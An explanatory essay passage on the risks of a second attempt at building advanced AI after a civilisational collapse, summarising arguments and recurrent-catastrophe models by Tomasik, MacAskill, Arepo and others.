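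Survivors might also rediscover alignment methods while rebuilding AI. Some current methods, including those that reward a model for good behaviour, are closely related to the methods that make it capable. If these alignment methods are enough to align superintelligence, a society able to build it would probably find them again. But if alignment needs a separate theory, society could rebuild advanced AI long before it learned how to make it safe.

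A second attempt could also be faster. Putz points out that investors who already knew AI is profitable might fund it earlier than the first civilisation did. That could leave less time for safety work.

### Institutions and rivalry after a catastrophe

The safety of a second attempt would depend on the governments in charge of it as well as on technical knowledge. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013), Brian Tomasik argues that catastrophes would make cooperation over AGI harder. His main concern is future suffering, which he thinks would be worse if rival groups raced to build whatever AGI they could get to work.

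Tomasik's argument depends mainly on war. He argues that most catastrophes would make war more likely, and that war tends to speed up technological development, make leaders accept more risk and leave countries too hostile to cooperate. His main precedent is nuclear weapons, which countries developed largely because of conflicts with their rivals. He guesses that a future with an AGI race could be anywhere from 10% to 1,000% worse than a cautious one, a wide range that mostly reflects how little is known.

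Tomasik also considers today's world unusually peaceful and humane by historical standards. A catastrophe that destroyed much of civilisation would be a "roll of the dice" on how society developed next. MacAskill makes a similar argument from regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. He expects a second attempt to be riskier because he thinks present society is on track to handle AI unusually well, though he calls this a low bar. A nuclear war could increase the risk further by destroying many of the leading democracies in North America and Europe.

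One reason for optimism is that advanced technology may require good institutions. Tomasik cites Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's theory that only societies in which many people share power can keep innovating. Societies ruled by a small elite can grow, but only while well behind the technological frontier. If the theory is right, the society that eventually reached AGI after a catastrophe would probably be fairly open.

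The theory is less reassuring after a collapse, because survivors with old books and machines would be catching up to technology that others had already developed, and the theory implies that a dictatorship could get a long way by copying. Tomasik thinks technology is more likely to return than democracy, since military rivalry forces states to develop technology. He cites present-day China as an advanced country that is not a democracy.

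In *Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?*, OscarD (2026) thinks it is too hasty to assume values and institutions would be worse after a recovery. OscarD imagines that a country losing the race to superintelligence starts a nuclear war, and the resulting nuclear winter cuts the world's population below a billion. OscarD argues that even then, people should be quite unsure whether the rebuilt world would be governed better or worse than today's.

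Tomasik also lists ways a catastrophe might improve cooperation. Hostile groups sometimes unite against a common threat, as in the 1954 Robbers Cave experiment, where two rival groups at a summer camp began to cooperate when they faced problems neither could solve alone. The United Nations came out of the Second World War. Tomasik calls the common-threat argument extremely speculative and notes that wars usually lead to more wars. He adds that people should never support catastrophes, even if the long-run effects were good.

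The argument that a second attempt would be riskier is strongest after a nuclear war, which would leave several democracies in ruins and the survivors with enemies. After an accidental pandemic, fear of a repeat could plausibly produce stronger international institutions, so it is much harder to judge whether a second attempt would be safer or riskier.

### Shorter and rarer setbacks

MacAskill counts only setbacks of at least 100 years, but a much shorter one could also force a second attempt at advanced AI. Suppose aligned superintelligence arrives in 2032 and a war in 2040 sets technology back ten years. The survivors would have the technology of 2030 and would have to repeat the most dangerous stage. If the same war came in 2200, even a setback of 100 years would leave them with the technology of 2100, when aligned superintelligence had already existed for decades. The need for a second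 attempt depends on whether the survivors lose all their aligned systems, not on the length of the setback.

Ten-year setbacks are probably more likely than 100-year ones, and one reader thought they might matter just as much. They should also be less dangerous, since more researchers, records and institutions would survive. To see how these effects could cancel out, suppose the first run carries a 10% risk:

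| Setback | Chance of it | Risk in the second run | Added to total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years or more | 5% | 10% | 0.45 points |
| About ten years | 20% | 3% | 0.54 points |

All these figures are invented. They show that a focus on the deepest collapses could miss half of the danger or more.

Another objection is that advanced AI would make deep setbacks rare. Robots cannot die in a pandemic and do not need farms. A few surviving AI systems could preserve practical skills in nearly every field, including those that would otherwise be lost if a small group of engineers died. On this view, a pandemic could cause a catastrophic setback only if it came before robots could do most human work.

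*Time of perils* lists further reasons, given by the researcher Carl Shulman, to expect less danger after advanced AI. Aligned AI could block misaligned AI and many other threats, AI systems could enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction indefinitely, and settlements in space could survive a disaster on Earth.

MacAskill thinks this underestimates how messy the first few decades could be. Several rival countries might control superintelligence, and none would trust another's system to police the world. AI could improve disease surveillance while also making biological weapons cheaper. A single trusted coalition controlling the leading AI might reduce the risk of war, but MacAskill recognises that it could also abuse its power. One reader added that trying to create such a coalition could itself provoke a war.

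The robot argument is also much stronger for pandemics than for nuclear war, which could destroy the robots too. Space settlements would help only once they could survive without supplies from Earth, and that might take a long time even with superintelligence.

### If each collapse makes the next recovery harder

MacAskill's formula for repeated setbacks gives every run the same odds. *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* instead models the probability that humanity will settle other star systems, which its author treats as lasting safety. In the model, humanity moves between stages such as pre-industrial, industrial, the "time of perils" (when people can destroy their own civilisation) and multiplanetary, with a set probability for each move.

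The simplest version keeps these probabilities the same after every collapse. In a second version, they depend on the number of past collapses, so recovery can become harder as people use up coal, phosphorus and other resources. A third also follows progress year by year through the time of perils, so it can include small setbacks. If the annual risk of a major collapse is 0.2%, a depression that delays progress by ten years lowers the chance of getting through safely by about 2%. If a collapse would cut humanity's long-term chances by a fifth, the depression reduces the value of the future by about 0.4%.

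Arepo (2023), in *an improved simple model of recurrent catastrophes*, separates the present time of perils from all later ones. Later civilisations would have at least one disaster to learn from, but they would lack most fossil fuels and have to get through their own equivalents of the Cuban missile crisis. *Two tools for rethinking existential risk* presents calculators for readers to try their own probabilities.

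A later essay by the same author reduces the problem to one formula. If r is the annual risk of collapse, N the years needed to get through the time of perils and f the factor by which each collapse slows the next civilisation, then the kth civilisation succeeds without another collapse with probability

(1 − r)^(N × f^(k−1)).

With N at 120 years, counted from the first nuclear weapons in 1945, the present civilisation has about 40 years left.

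| Civilisation | Years at risk | Chance of success at 0.1% a year | Chance of success at 0.3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present one | 40 | 96% | 89% |
| Second, no slower | 120 | 89% | 70% |
| Second, 1.4 times slower | 170 | 84% | 60% |
| Second, four times slower | 480 | 62% | 24% |
| Second, 16 times slower | 1,920 | 15% | 0.3% |

Even if resources are no scarcer, the second civilisation does worse than the present one because it has to repeat the 80 years that the present one has already been through. In the worst cases, a collapse is nearly as bad for humanity's long-term prospects as extinction, even if survivors rebuild industry.

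Nobody knows the right value of f. Scrap metal and old books could lower it, though the author expects only a small effect. The 120-year figure is also a guess, based partly on doubling Elon Musk's estimate of the time needed to settle Mars. The time at risk could be much shorter if superintelligence arrived soon after a civilisation regained modern computers and then made that civilisation secure. The models include little detail about AI and leave out changes in values after a collapse.

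*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) simulates collapse and recovery over 1,000 years in ten imagined futures. Technology grows while a civilisation uses up its resources. The civilisation collapses when they run out or, in some of the futures, at random. It then lies dormant for a few decades or longer before regaining part of its original resources.

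In the future called "Living with the Land", resources last 240 years the first time. After 100 dormant years, only a tenth of them return, which is enough for 24 more years before the next collapse. The civilisation is active for just 38% of the millennium. In seven of the ten futures, the civilisation collapsed in all 200 simulations.

Blanco and colleagues found that the outcome usually depended most on how fast a civilisation used resources and how much of them it regained. The share of technology that survived a collapse had a negligible effect, largely because they count any civilisation with resources left as active, however primitive. But surviving technology would matter a great deal for a second attempt at AI. They also chose the resource and recovery figures to suit each imagined future rather than deriving them from observations, so seven collapses out of ten is not an estimate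 of how likely a real civilisation is to collapse.
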